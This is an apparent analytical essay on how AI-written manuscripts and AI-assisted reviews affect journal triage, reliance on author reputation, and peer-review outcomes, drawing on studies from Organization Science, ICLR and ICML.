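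Some of those 144 papers may have deserved review. If fluent prose had misled editors into passing weak papers, reviewers would probably have rejected the AI-written ones more often than the rest. Among reviewed papers with a recorded outcome, the journal rejected 305 of the 360 that scored above 30% (85%) and 1,436 of the 1,866 that scored lower (77%). This moderate difference suggests that editors gave heavily AI-written papers slightly too much credit or judged the others a little more strictly, but not that polish routinely deceived them. The comparison assumes that reviewers can spot weak research better than editors can.

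The table probably slightly understates the prospects of the most AI-heavy papers. It records neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise for 46 of the 144, presumably because most were still under review. Of the 98 with an outcome, 15 received an invitation. If the other 46 did equally well, the share of all submissions in this group that received one would rise from 3.2% to nearly 5%, still less than half the rate for papers with little or no AI writing.

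### The prose, the research or the author?

Editors might desk-reject heavily AI-written papers because they dislike the prose, because the research is weak, or because of who wrote them. To separate these explanations, Gartenberg and colleagues used regressions, which estimate how the chance of desk rejection changes with one feature while holding others constant.

In a model that accounted for readability and submission date, a paper with an AI score of 100% was about 27 percentage points more likely to be desk-rejected than one with a score of 0%. The difference fell to about 19 points when the model also accounted for the editor and for whether all the authors worked in countries where English is not the main language.

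Readability mattered much less. An abstract one standard deviation easier to read was 2.3 percentage points less likely to be desk rejected. Abstracts scoring above 70% were on average about 1.3 standard deviations harder to read than those scoring below 15%. That difference would explain only about three points of the gap between the two groups.

Gartenberg and colleagues infer that editors noticed weaknesses in the research as well as the writing. They may be right, but readability formulas don't measure most of what makes prose sound machine-written. If editors rejected papers because they were tired of ChatGPT's stock phrases, the regression results could be the same.

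The researchers also compared papers by the same author that had high and low AI scores. In this comparison, the AI score no longer had a statistically significant effect on the decision, while readability still did. This suggests that the earlier effect reflected the kind of author who relies heavily on AI. Such authors may be newer to the field or less familiar with what the journal's editors want, and much of their work might have been rejected however they had written it.

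Gartenberg and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor record of AI-heavy papers. Authors may turn to AI as a last resort when a manuscript is weak, or they may accept what the model writes without enough thought. If either were common among authors who submit repeatedly, their AI-heavy papers should do worse than their other papers, but the analysis found no clear sign of that.

However, a non-significant result doesn't show that the effect is zero. Only authors with several submissions can contribute to a same-author comparison, and many probably appear just once, since the data contain 11,887 authors but 6,957 papers. Editors may also favour or distrust particular authors, which would be hard to separate from the quality of their work. Gartenberg and colleagues acknowledge these problems, but argue that the consequences for the journal are similar in any case, because it is receiving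 too many AI submissions.

### Did the editors know?

Gartenberg and colleagues write that editors rejected these papers "likely without recognizing the writing as AI-generated". They infer this from the period they studied, and as editors of the journal they have some idea of how their colleagues work. But they don't report asking the editors, and they did not test whether editors could recognize AI writing.

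The inference is safer for 2023 than for 2025. Papers scoring above 70% became steadily more common over the period, so many arrived after editors had already seen a good deal of ChatGPT's prose. By 2026 some editors were openly complaining about it. In a law journal editorial, *Welcome to the ‘Slop-verse’. AI and Writing about Law and Technology*, Crawley (2026) describes the journal's editors as angry and calls language models' writing "boorish, repetitive, empty". Crawley adds that the models can imitate scholarly work partly because academic writing had already become generic.

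If editors recognised AI text and rejected papers because of it, the high desk rejection rate would partly reflect their dislike of AI and would be weaker evidence about the quality of the research. To test this, researchers could give editors the same study in a human-written and an AI-written version, as Feld and colleagues did with original and professionally edited economics papers, and then ask which texts they thought a model had written.

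### "More complex" or "worse written"?

The *Organization Science* study and the preprint study by Kusumegi and colleagues mostly observed the same thing but described it differently. The first reports that writing quality has declined since ChatGPT, which seems to contradict the idea that AI polishes every paper. The second treats AI-assisted prose as more sophisticated.

Both studies find that AI-assisted abstracts have lower Flesch Reading Ease scores. Kusumegi and colleagues treat a low score as complexity, a traditional mark of good scholarship, whereas Gartenberg and colleagues treat it as poor writing and find that the average abstract was 1.28 standard deviations worse in January 2026 than in January 2021. The same change would count as an increase in sophistication by Kusumegi and colleagues' measure.

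Results on the other measures in the *Organization Science* study were mixed. AI-written abstracts contained more jargon and more abstract nouns such as "operationalization". But they also used the passive voice less, hedged less and gave more specifics, such as numbers, all of which the researchers count as improvements. Nearly all the pre-publication reviews of the study questioned whether such measures capture writing quality. In a note, Gartenberg and colleagues reply that "all traditional writing quality metrics" decline with AI use, but by their own account three of the measures improved.

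None of these measures counts grammatical errors, so the fall in readability is compatible with Hansen's premise that AI papers are polished on the surface. But the *Organization Science* data cast doubt on Hansen's conclusion that this polish is enough to get a shallow paper past an editor.

### Who does the extra work

At *Organization Science*, much of the burden stayed with the editors, although Hansen had expected it to move to reviewers. The journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to about 60. This kept the number of manuscripts per deputy editor and per reviewer roughly steady, and in some cases reduced the load on senior editors. Some deputy editors, who are volunteers, still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year, about one every working day.

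AI-written papers take up editors' time even when most of them are rejected. An editor had to read and decide on each of the 736 papers with AI scores above 30% that never reached reviewers. A journal that cannot recruit more editors would have to spend less time on each manuscript, and hurried editors are likely to make more mistakes of both kinds. *Organization Science* has two levels of editors who can reject a paper before review, so its results may not apply to a journal where one editor decides from the abstract.

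### Where the rejected papers went

Very few of the articles *Organization Science* has published show much AI writing. The vast majority of their abstracts score below 15%, and a few score between 15% and 30%. To see whether AI-heavy papers were published elsewhere, Gartenberg and colleagues searched for manuscripts the journal had rejected.

They found that 1.9% of the rejected papers scoring above 70% had been published in a journal, compared with 0.8% of those scoring below 15%. None of the papers above 70% had appeared in a top or otherwise selective journal, while some of the low-scoring papers had. The article also says that papers with very low scores were the most likely to be published in any journal, which seems to contradict these rates. It may be referring to numbers instead, since about 33 low-scoring papers were published (0.8% of 4,180), compared with about 8 high-scoring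 ones (1.9% of 412).

With only about eight papers in one group, the difference in rates is weak evidence. The rates are also suspiciously low, given that about 80% of rejected manuscripts in Siler's study of medical journals were eventually published elsewhere. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that many of the papers they could not find are still under review at other journals. But the low-scoring group is much larger than the 2,328 low-scoring papers the journal has rejected since ChatGPT's release, so it must include older papers, whose authors have had years to publish them. The search probably missed many papers, perhaps because authors change titles between journals. At most, the search shows that some heavily AI-written papers get published after a rejection.

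### Reports from other journals

In WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*, Pierce said editors elsewhere "had a sense that this was going on", but nobody had hard evidence. The closest thing to a second test is *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, in which Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on about 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten American Association for Cancer Research journals between 2021 and 2024. For 2024, the detector flagged 23% of abstracts and 10% of methods sections. The share of flagged abstracts ranged from 12–15% at three journals to 28–33% at two others.

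Manuscripts with AI-generated text had a "substantially higher" rejection rate before peer review, whether or not their authors worked in English-speaking countries. Evanko and Di Natale's summary doesn't give the size of the difference, and the detector could not distinguish text generated by a model from text translated or edited by one. Still, the same pattern in a field so far from management makes it less likely that *Organization Science* is a special case.

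Other journals have reported growth in submissions without measuring AI use. *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles* (Belshaw, 2026) reports that the editors of *Learning, Media and Technology* received about 300 manuscripts a year five years ago and about 1,300 last year, and expect more than 2,000 in 2026. In the Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026), editors in applied linguistics and writing studies say that submissions doubled or even tripled in a year, and describe authors completing major revisions in a single evening. These increases are much larger than the 42% at *Organization Science*, but without AI scores it is hard to know how much of the growth is due to AI.

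The editors of *Learning, Media and Technology* write that their publisher is "very content" with the extra copy. Belshaw sympathizes with the editors over their workload but complains that nearly all their proposed remedies place the burden on individual authors, although publishers profit from the volume and universities reward it. If Belshaw is right, those who must read the extra papers have little influence over the incentives that produce them.

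Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, describes papers much like those Hansen had in mind. She says in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles "a kind of sheen" that makes them sound better, but "the underlying argument isn't quite there". An editor at a computer science journal is developing an AI system that will question authors about their submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers submitting AI-assisted papers they 'don't understand'* (2026).

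These accounts support Hansen's description of the manuscripts better than they support the prediction about triage, because the editors noticed the problem. They are also a biased sample, since editors can only complain about the AI-written papers they recognised.

Reviewers are better placed to see those. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, reports that in two months three reputable journals each asked him to review a paper that he judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, and in each case he found the disclosure missing or incomplete. He told the editors, who said they would not act on it but that he could raise his concerns in a critical review. Munger relied on his own judgment, so he may have been wrong about some of the papers. But his account suggests that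 a heavily AI-written paper can reach reviewers even when no one mistakes it for human work, if the journal has no policy that lets its editors stop it.

Papers written with some AI assistance get published in large numbers. A study of the biomedical archive PubMed Central estimated that AI models had helped write 52% of papers published in 2024 and 77% of those published in 2025, including nearly 90% in December 2025. These figures come from a Chinese news report, 王 (2026), *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* ("90% of biomedical papers show signs of AI assistance").

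The contrast with the mostly human-written articles in *Organization Science* arises partly because the studies used different methods. The PubMed Central study looked for words that models overuse, with a technique designed to be more sensitive than earlier ones. It detects even papers in which a model only corrected the grammar, which might well score below 15% on Pangram. Fields also differ in how much they use AI. The estimate covers only published papers, so it can't show whether AI-assisted manuscripts were more or less likely than others to pass triage. But biomedical editors are unlikely to be turning away most papers with any trace of AI, because that would leave them very few to publish.

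## What do editors rely on when writing no longer separates papers?

Editors who learn less from the prose still have to decide which manuscripts to send to reviewers. Kusumegi and colleagues predict that editors and reviewers "may increasingly rely on status markers", such as the authors' reputations and institutions. Researchers from little-known universities could then lose, during initial screening, some of what they gained when language models made it easier to write good English.

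### Ignore, referee or trust

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models what happens when papers become cheap to write but remain expensive to check. Each author has a reputation ρ, the probability that any one of their papers is correct. Readers know ρ and choose what to do with each paper:

- Ignore it, which is worth 0.
- Verify it, for instance by checking the proofs or rerunning the analysis, and use it only if it is correct. This is worth ρV − c.
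- Trust it without checking. This is worth ρV − (1 − ρ)D.

V is the value of using a correct result, D is the damage from using a wrong one, and c is the effort of checking. At a journal, ignoring a result means desk-rejecting the paper, verifying it means sending the paper to referees, and trusting it means accepting the paper on reputation or giving established authors a lighter review.

Suppose V = 1 and D = 2, so a wrong result does twice as much harm as a correct one does good. Verifying a paper is better than ignoring it if the author's reputation, ρ, is above the checking cost, c, and better than trusting it if ρ is below 1 − c/2. If c is 0.3, the journal referees papers from authors with reputations between 0.30 and 0.85. If c is 0.6, it referees only those from authors between 0.60 and 0.70. If c is two thirds, it referees nothing, accepts every paper from authors with reputations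 above two thirds and rejects the rest.

Checking becomes harder because reviewers have a fixed amount of attention. When writing takes less effort, authors write more, and more papers compete for the same hours. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that if reviewers spread their time evenly, k times as many papers would each get about 1/k as much checking. Kuhle's readers instead save their attention for authors they are unsure about.

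The table applies the formulas to the settings of Kuhle's graph, in which reputations are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An author gets one unit of benefit from writing a paper and another if readers use it.

| Checking cost | Reputations the journal referees | Share of papers it rejects unread | Share it referees | Share it accepts on reputation | Errors among accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
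| 0.3 | 0.30–0.85 | 20% | 59% | 20% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 0.60–0.70 | 44% | 12% | 44% | 13% |
| 2/3 | none | 50% | 0% | 50% | 17% |

The effort of checking rises from 0.3 to 0.6 only if writing takes about 80% less effort. Authors then produce nearly five times as many papers, while the journal referees the same number. The last row shows the limit as the effort of writing approaches zero.

An author with a reputation of 0.5 loses when the checking cost rises from 0.3 to 0.6. At 0.3, the journal referees this author's papers and accepts the half that are correct. At 0.6, it rejects them all unread, so readers lose the correct half too. An author with a reputation of 0.8 gains, because the journal stops checking their papers and accepts them all, so readers also get the one in five that is wrong.

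The assumptions in Kuhle's model favor reputation. Kuhle assumes that everybody knows exactly how reliable each author is, whereas real editors have to guess from institutions and publication lists, which also depend on money, connections and age. Reputations in the model never change, so it omits a further problem for newcomers, who can't build a record if nobody reads their papers. Kuhle also assumes that authors stay as reliable when they write five times as much, but a famous laboratory that hands much of its work to a language model might no longer deserve its old reputation.

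Kuhle also leaves out the brief reading that editors do before deciding, which still stopped most of the heavily AI-written papers at *Organization Science*. That journal recruited more editors too. In Kuhle's model, if writing a paper takes half the effort, a field can still referee the same people by doubling its reviewing attention.

### When checking gets cheaper faster than writing

Outsiders can benefit in the same model. If the attention needed for a check falls proportionally more than the cost of writing, the journal referees papers from a wider range of authors. In one of Kuhle's examples, the cost of writing falls by half and the attention per check by three quarters, and the journal then referees every paper.

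In computer-checked mathematics, readers don't have to rely on the author's reputation to judge whether a proof is correct. An author can write the proof in a programming language called Lean, and software then confirms that each step follows from the stated assumptions. Readers need to check only that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper.

Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, formalise part of their mathematical model of journals in Lean. The formalisation covers selected algebraic steps, while other results rest on written proofs and one policy comparison relies partly on numerical computation. A referee can be sure of the formalised steps with almost no effort, but still has to read the rest. Lean also can't show that the assumptions describe real journals or that the results are new or important.

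Bichler and Gopal distinguish this technical validation from a judgment of significance. In their view, a journal's contribution is to have accountable people make that judgment under criteria set by a scholarly community. They do not assume that people judge significance better than AI does.

An easy check for errors doesn't remove papers that are correct but unimportant. In Bichler and Gopal's model, the value of screening better for significance, relative to catching more errors, depends on how many of these papers a journal receives for each flawed one. If a journal received 300 correct but unimportant papers and 100 flawed ones, a small improvement in spotting the unimportant papers would be worth about three times as much as an equal improvement in catching errors, before some adjustments.

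They cite an experiment in which 936 autonomous AI agents produced 936 studies in twelve weeks. In blinded comparisons, these studies scored higher than recent human preprints on rigour but lower on novelty and significance. If many submissions come to resemble these studies, checking for errors will leave editors with many sound papers, and editors may again rely on authors' names to guess which are important.

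Journals in other fields can check some things easily, but few of those checks are as informative as a formal proof. The reviewing system for the main computational linguistics conferences now uses software to look for references to papers that do not exist, according to *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* (2026), a blog post by an editor of the journal *TACL*. Authors can run similar software and fix the references before submitting. Fourie (2026), in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, argues that authors can do the same with any rule-based check, fixing what it catches without improving the research. Lean is harder to game this way because authors can fix a failed check only by supplying a valid proof.

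### More submissions, noisier reviews

Bergstrom and Gross model who submits to a selective journal, leaving out reputation. Authors in the model have a rough idea of how good their own papers are. Submitting has a cost c, mainly effort and delay, and acceptance brings a reward v. An author submits if the chance of acceptance is at least c/v, which is 20% when the reward is five times the cost.

Suppose an author knows that a paper is average, with quality 0, and the journal accepts papers whose review score is at least 1. If reviews are fairly accurate, with a typical error of 0.5, the paper's chance of acceptance is 2%. The chance rises to 16% with an error of 1 and 31% with an error of 2. The author would submit only in the last case. This assumes a fixed threshold, but a journal with limited space would have to raise it as more papers arrived.

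Bergstrom and Gross describe a feedback loop. More submissions force editors to overwork their best reviewers or invite less suitable ones, so reviews become less accurate. This encourages more authors to take a chance on submitting, which increases submissions again. Rejected authors also learn less about their papers from inaccurate reviews and are more likely to try another journal of the same rank. Even a temporary surge can have lasting effects, because reviews stay less accurate for a while after it ends.

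Their model doesn't include language models and takes the supply of manuscripts as given. AI writing would probably strengthen the loop by adding manuscripts and making each one easier to submit. If the burden of submitting halved, an author who used to need a 20% chance of acceptance would need only 10%. The burden is likely to fall by less than half, because much of it is the wait for a decision, which AI writing does not shorten.

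Desk rejection can relieve the pressure. Bergstrom and Gross find that, when there is a single journal, it benefits authors, reviewers and readers, but less so if the editor's first impression is inaccurate. Losing prose as a clue makes that impression less accurate, and so makes desk rejection somewhat less useful.

Noisy evidence also gives editors a reason to pay attention to names. Suppose an editor expects a certain quality from a given kind of author, and the quality of such authors' papers varies around that expectation with a standard deviation of 1. If review error also has a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate of a paper's quality gives equal weight to the review and the editor's expectation. If the error's standard deviation is 2, the best estimate gives the review only 20% of the weight and the expectation 80%. The editor would rely more on the author's status without having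 become more prejudiced.

### Rejected because nobody was free to read it

In December 2026, the computational biologist Turner reported in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* that a journal that had run out of reviewers turned down a manuscript by him and his collaborators without review. In its rejection letter, the journal blamed a "dramatic increase" in submissions. Readers of the preprint can't infer anything about its quality from the rejection, because nobody at the journal had judged it.

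Fourie examines how such rejections change the value of a strong affiliation. In his running example, expert reviewers judge a quarter of the papers without error. The journal either rejects the rest unread or gives them to software that passes 75% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. Readers can see the authors' affiliations and whether the journal approved the paper, but not how it decided.

Suppose 60% of the papers from one group of authors are good, compared with 30% from another. If the journal rejects the papers it cannot read, 53% of the stronger group's unapproved papers are good, compared with 24% of the weaker group's, a gap of 29 percentage points. If software screens the unread papers instead, the figures are 25% and 9%, a gap of 16 points. Rejecting papers unread therefore gives readers more reason to judge unapproved papers by affiliation, even if the editor never looked at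 a name.

The comparison reverses when both groups mostly write good papers. If 90% of one group's papers and 70% of the other's are good, the gap is 23 points when the journal rejects papers unread and 33 when software screens them. The first example is probably closer to selective journals, where most submissions would fail a careful review.

### One paper, two names

These models assume that names influence decisions, and there is experimental evidence that they influence reviewers. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a finance manuscript by two of its own authors: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. They worked at the same institute, so affiliation could not affect the result. Nobody had posted or presented the manuscript, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it.

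The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* sent 3,299 invitations to review the paper. For the main comparison, the invitations named no author. Reviewers who accepted received a manuscript that named only Smith, only Inoua or neither, and 313 of them sent reports.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
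| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions, so the name evidently still influenced them after they had read the manuscript. Kuhle cites this experiment in support of his model, but it also shows a weakness in the model, which assumes that refereeing reveals whether a paper is correct, whoever wrote it. If names affect referees as well as editors, an unknown author whose paper is sent for review is still at a disadvantage.

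Other invitations named an author, and the name affected how many researchers agreed to review. Among those who replied, 39% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 31% when it named nobody and 29% when it named Inoua. A famous author's paper may find reviewers more easily, which matters more as reviewers become scarce. Reviewers who accepted knowing that Inoua was the author judged the paper less harshly. Inoua's disadvantage compared with fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant in this group, while Smith's advantage remained when reviewers accepted knowing that Smith was the author.

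The experiment used one paper and an extreme difference in fame, and the reviewers knew they were in a study. Ordinary differences in status probably matter less. Still, replacing Inoua's name with Smith's lowered the rejection rate by more than 40 percentage points. In the experiment by Feld and colleagues, professional editing raised economists' stated chance of accepting a paper for a conference by about 8 points. The two experiments measured different outcomes, but a famous name seems able to help a paper much more than good prose does.

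*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, a broader comparison of 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences, points the same way. When reviewers could see authors' names, newcomers to a conference wrote fewer of its papers than expected. But the conferences chose their own review rules, and newcomers may prefer to submit where reviewing is anonymous.

None of this tests how editors make decisions at the desk. Anonymous review usually hides authors' names from reviewers but not from editors. In finance, a connection to an editor raises the chance of publication in that editor's journal, according to earlier research cited in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026). That may be favouritism, or editors may know which of their contacts are doing good work.

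### Have editors relied more on names since 2023?

No study seems to have measured whether editors have given more weight to affiliation or track record since language models spread, so for now this shift at journals is only a prediction.

Desk rejections have increased in some places. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) reports that they rose 72% between 2022 and 2025, while decisions on submissions rose 43%. The number of desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49. Kuhle's model predicts more desk rejections, but a fall in the quality of submissions would also cause them to rise. We would need to know whose papers the editors rejected to tell these two explanations apart.

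Gartenberg and colleagues found that teams based entirely outside the main English-speaking countries were about 32 percentage points more likely to be desk-rejected at *Organization Science*, controlling for readability and AI use. They note that differences in topics, theory and methods may explain much of this gap. The estimate pools submissions from before and after ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't show whether location mattered more afterward.

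The *TACL* editor's post describes a different response to the flood of submissions. The journal's editors desk-reject two thirds of submissions in some months, for reasons that include wrong format, invented references, AI authorship, an unsuitable topic and weak content, but not the authors' standing. In November 2026 the editor added unclear writing to the list, explaining that many AI-written papers have good sentences but paragraphs that do not fit together. Some editors may therefore still learn something from the writing by looking at the argument instead of the grammar. But editors who give these reasons may still unconsciously prefer familiar names, and this editor admits that unusual papers are more likely to be rejected for their content.

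The closest observed case comes from hiring. Cui and colleagues found that, after Freelancer.com introduced its AI letter writer, the link between a worker's reputation score and the chance of a callback grew 22% stronger, while the link between reputation and job offers did not change detectably. Employers thus seem to have increased their reliance on reputation mainly when deciding whom to talk to, which resembles triage, rather than whom to hire. But the website summarises each worker's record in a score and uses it to rank applications, so reputation is easier to use there than at a journal.

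Journals already have the data to test directly whether editors now rely more on who the authors are. *Organization Science*, for example, has counted how many papers each team's members submitted to it over the previous 15 years. Its editors could check whether that number, or the authors' publication records, predicts desk rejection more strongly after 2022 than before. A journal could also hide the names on a random half of its submissions from the triage editor and see whose papers fare differently.

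## Do reviewers who use AI catch what the desk lets through?

An editor who can't judge a manuscript from its prose can let reviewers decide instead of relying on the author's name. Sending more papers to review saves some strong ones that a hurried editor would have rejected, but only if the reviews are informative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an editor sends out 100 doubtful papers, 30 of them strong. Careful reviewers might recommend 80% of the strong papers and 20% of the weak ones, so the journal would accept 24 strong papers and 14 weak ones. If the reviews carried no information and the journal still accepted 38 papers, about 11 would be strong and 27 weak. Drawing lots at the desk would work as well and take up no reviewers' time.

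Reviewers can use the same language models as authors. Some use them to edit the English in their reports, and others use them to write reports on papers they haven't read.

### What AI-heavy reviews discuss

Gartenberg and colleagues scored both submissions and reviews at *Organization Science*. They ran Pangram on 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026, leaving out the 21% that reviewers had uploaded as PDFs. By the end of that period, over 30% of reviews showed some AI writing. The share scoring 30–70% grew fastest. Reviews scoring above 70% were still uncommon, and there were apparently only 118 of them.

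To find out what these reviews discussed, the researchers counted words linked to five topics, such as "mechanism" and "framework" for theory or "sample" and "panel" for data. They compared reviews of the same manuscript and adjusted for each reviewer's usual emphasis, in case AI users review different papers or have different interests. Compared with a review scoring 0%, a review scoring 100%:

- gave more of its attention to theory, by 0.25 standard deviations
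- gave less of its attention to data, by 0.28 standard deviations
- was harder to read, by 2.4 standard deviations of Flesch Reading Ease
- was about the same length, at roughly 1,100 words

The shifts in topic are modest and imprecise. For data, the plausible range is about 0.07 to 0.49 standard deviations. Word counts are also a crude measure of attention. If language models simply use words such as "framework" more often, some of the extra theory may be a matter of style. And because the researchers measured each topic's share, more theory words automatically lower the shares of the other topics.

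*Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from reviews at two machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. After language models spread, reviews became longer and more fluent, with more summary and less discussion of originality or whether others could replicate the work. The differences were clearer when the researchers compared AI-assisted reviews with the rest, but they also found that the topics AI-assisted reviews covered made the recommendations slightly more informative.

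These changes are a problem for an editor who screens leniently at the desk. When a fluent manuscript rests on weak data, that editor needs a reviewer who will examine the data.

### Are editors ignoring these reviews?

At *Organization Science*, papers with more AI writing in their reviews were about as likely to be rejected as other reviewed papers. Gartenberg and colleagues estimate that moving from entirely human-written to entirely AI-written reviews would raise the chance of rejection by 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 6.1. They conclude that editors are "very likely" ignoring AI reviews and relying on their own judgment or the human reviewers.

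The estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion. It is compatible with a rejection rate anywhere from 9 points lower to 15 points higher. The researchers got similar results when they checked whether a paper had at least one review scoring above 70%, but such reviews were rare.

Editors could be following AI reviews even if a precise estimate put the reviews' effect on the rejection rate at zero. Suppose AI-written reviews recommended rejection as often as human ones, but for papers picked at random, and editors always followed the recommendations. The rejection rate would stay the same, but the journal would reject more strong papers and accept more weak ones.

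A better test would be whether editors' decisions follow human reviewers' recommendations more closely than those of AI-heavy reviews on the same papers. Gartenberg and colleagues don't report this, but *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) includes a similar comparison for ICLR 2026, using 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI review. If we pick one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the accepted paper has the higher average human review score about 82% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure is 71% for AI reviews and 88% for all reviews together.

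So decisions followed human scores more closely than AI scores, which we would expect if area chairs, who act as the conference's editors, gave AI reviews less weight. But AI scores may also have been less accurate about qualities that area chairs could see for themselves. ICLR tells area chairs to use their own assessment as well as the reviews. The higher figure for all reviews makes it unlikely that they ignored AI reviews completely, though averaging more scores also reduces noise.

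ICLR told its area chairs which reviews two detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated, information that editors at most journals don't have. Without such flags, people may still recognise the most obvious cases. Of 58 ICLR reviews that authors publicly or privately accused of being AI-written, Pangram classed 50 as fully AI-generated and two as fully human.

### Higher scores at ICLR 2024

The best-known evidence that AI-assisted reviews affect decisions comes from *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran the detector GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews of the 7,404 submissions to ICLR 2024. After subtracting GPTZero's false positive rate, which they estimated from reviews written before ChatGPT, they concluded that at least 15.8% of the reviews were AI-assisted. Almost half of the submissions received at least one AI-assisted review.

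The researchers first compared the scores from AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper. The AI-assisted scores were 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time.

The researchers then compared acceptance rates between matched papers. For example, they matched a paper that had one AI-assisted review and human scores of 5, 6 and 6 with a paper on a similar topic that had the same three human scores and a fourth human review. They let the fourth score differ because the AI-assisted reviewer might have affected the decision by giving a higher one. Among 5,132 matched submissions, those with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, whose matched human scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points, on top of an acceptance rate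 of 73.6%.

The acceptance effect looks large for such a small difference in scores. If one of four reviews is 0.14 points higher, the average rises by 0.035. Even if a one-point rise took a paper from certain rejection to certain acceptance, 0.035 points would add only 3.5 percentage points. Either the fluent text of AI-assisted reviews also persuaded area chairs, or the estimate is somewhat too high. Given the statistical uncertainty, the effect could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points, and the matched papers may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see.

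They also could not tell a reviewer who used AI to correct a few sentences from one who pasted in a finished report, and they did not measure whether the extra acceptances were mistakes. When an AI-assisted reviewer gives a higher score, that reviewer might be too generous, or a reviewer working without AI might have been too harsh.

### How both results can be true

The estimates from ICLR and *Organization Science* differ less than they seem to. For a journal paper with two reviews, the *Organization Science* estimate is consistent with a rejection rate anywhere from 4 points lower to 8 points higher when one review changes from fully human to fully AI-written. The 3.1-point effect at ICLR falls within that range.

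The two venues also decide differently. A senior editor at *Organization Science* reads long reports and decides whether a paper is worth revising, while an area chair at ICLR has numerical scores and a stated acceptance threshold. A slightly generous score matters most near that threshold. The journal rejects more than three quarters of the papers it reviews, so a more favorable report may often not change the decision.

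Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, suggest another reason why higher scores may not change many decisions. They compared how reviewers at ICLR 2024 and 2025 scored papers with and without signs of AI assistance:

| Average score | Human-written papers | AI-assisted papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews without signs of AI | 5.12 | 4.15 | 0.97 |
| AI-assisted reviews | 5.37 | 4.78 | 0.59 |

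AI-assisted reviewers gave higher scores to papers written with and without AI, but AI-assisted papers gained more. When Sharma and colleagues accounted for the quality of the papers, they found that AI-assisted reviewers were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and that AI-assisted papers were more often weak. The larger gain therefore need not mean that language models favour their own prose.

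Many of those papers would have been rejected even with the extra points, so average scores could rise a good deal more than acceptances. But an editor who has sent out doubtful papers needs reviewers who aren't lenient toward weak ones. Reviewers who used AI as an assistant still separated strong papers from weak ones much better than a model did when Sharma and colleagues had it write reviews by itself.

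In the same study, area chairs who used AI to write their recommendations were more likely to accept a paper than other area chairs were when the reviewer scores were the same. Recommendations written entirely by a model tended to be harsher, so the area chairs who used AI were probably not just copying a model's verdict.

### What the conferences found in 2025 and 2026

AI use in reviews has kept growing, although estimates for different years use different methods. Sharma and colleagues estimate that AI substantially modified 27% of reviews at ICLR 2025. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram's developers that about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were entirely AI-generated. More than half of the 2026 reviews showed some sign of AI use, according to a *Nature* report listed by Ben's Bites.

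ICLR's own account (ICLR, 2026) gives no percentage, but it reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews and that the organisers ran detectors on all of them. Reviewers could use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Because detectors make mistakes and some AI-assisted reviews are sound, area chairs treated a flag as one sign of low quality, much like an unusually short review. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for poor work would lose their place in the reviewer pool. In November 2025, ICLR had also threatened to reject the papers of reviewers who posted false claims or invented references.

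The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) punished reviewers for the use of AI itself if they had agreed not to use it. In 2026 it assigned each reviewer to one of two policies. One banned language models entirely, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review. No reviewer who strongly preferred the second policy was assigned to the first.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 ICML reviewers who were barred from using AI had used it in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. ICML deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of theirs. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions. ICML requires authors to nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper they submit, and those who submitted the rejected papers had nominated 398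 of the 506 reviewers.

The organisers checked every case by hand and estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly accused even one reviewer. They did not judge the quality of the reviews or of the rejected papers. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows such rejections "regardless of the merit of the submission", and co-authors who had broken no rule had their papers rejected too.

ICML almost certainly caught only a minority of violations. In an anonymous survey of 1,486 reviewers, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). Of those under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one use that it did not allow. Fewer than a tenth of the conference's reviewers answered, so the true rates could be quite different.

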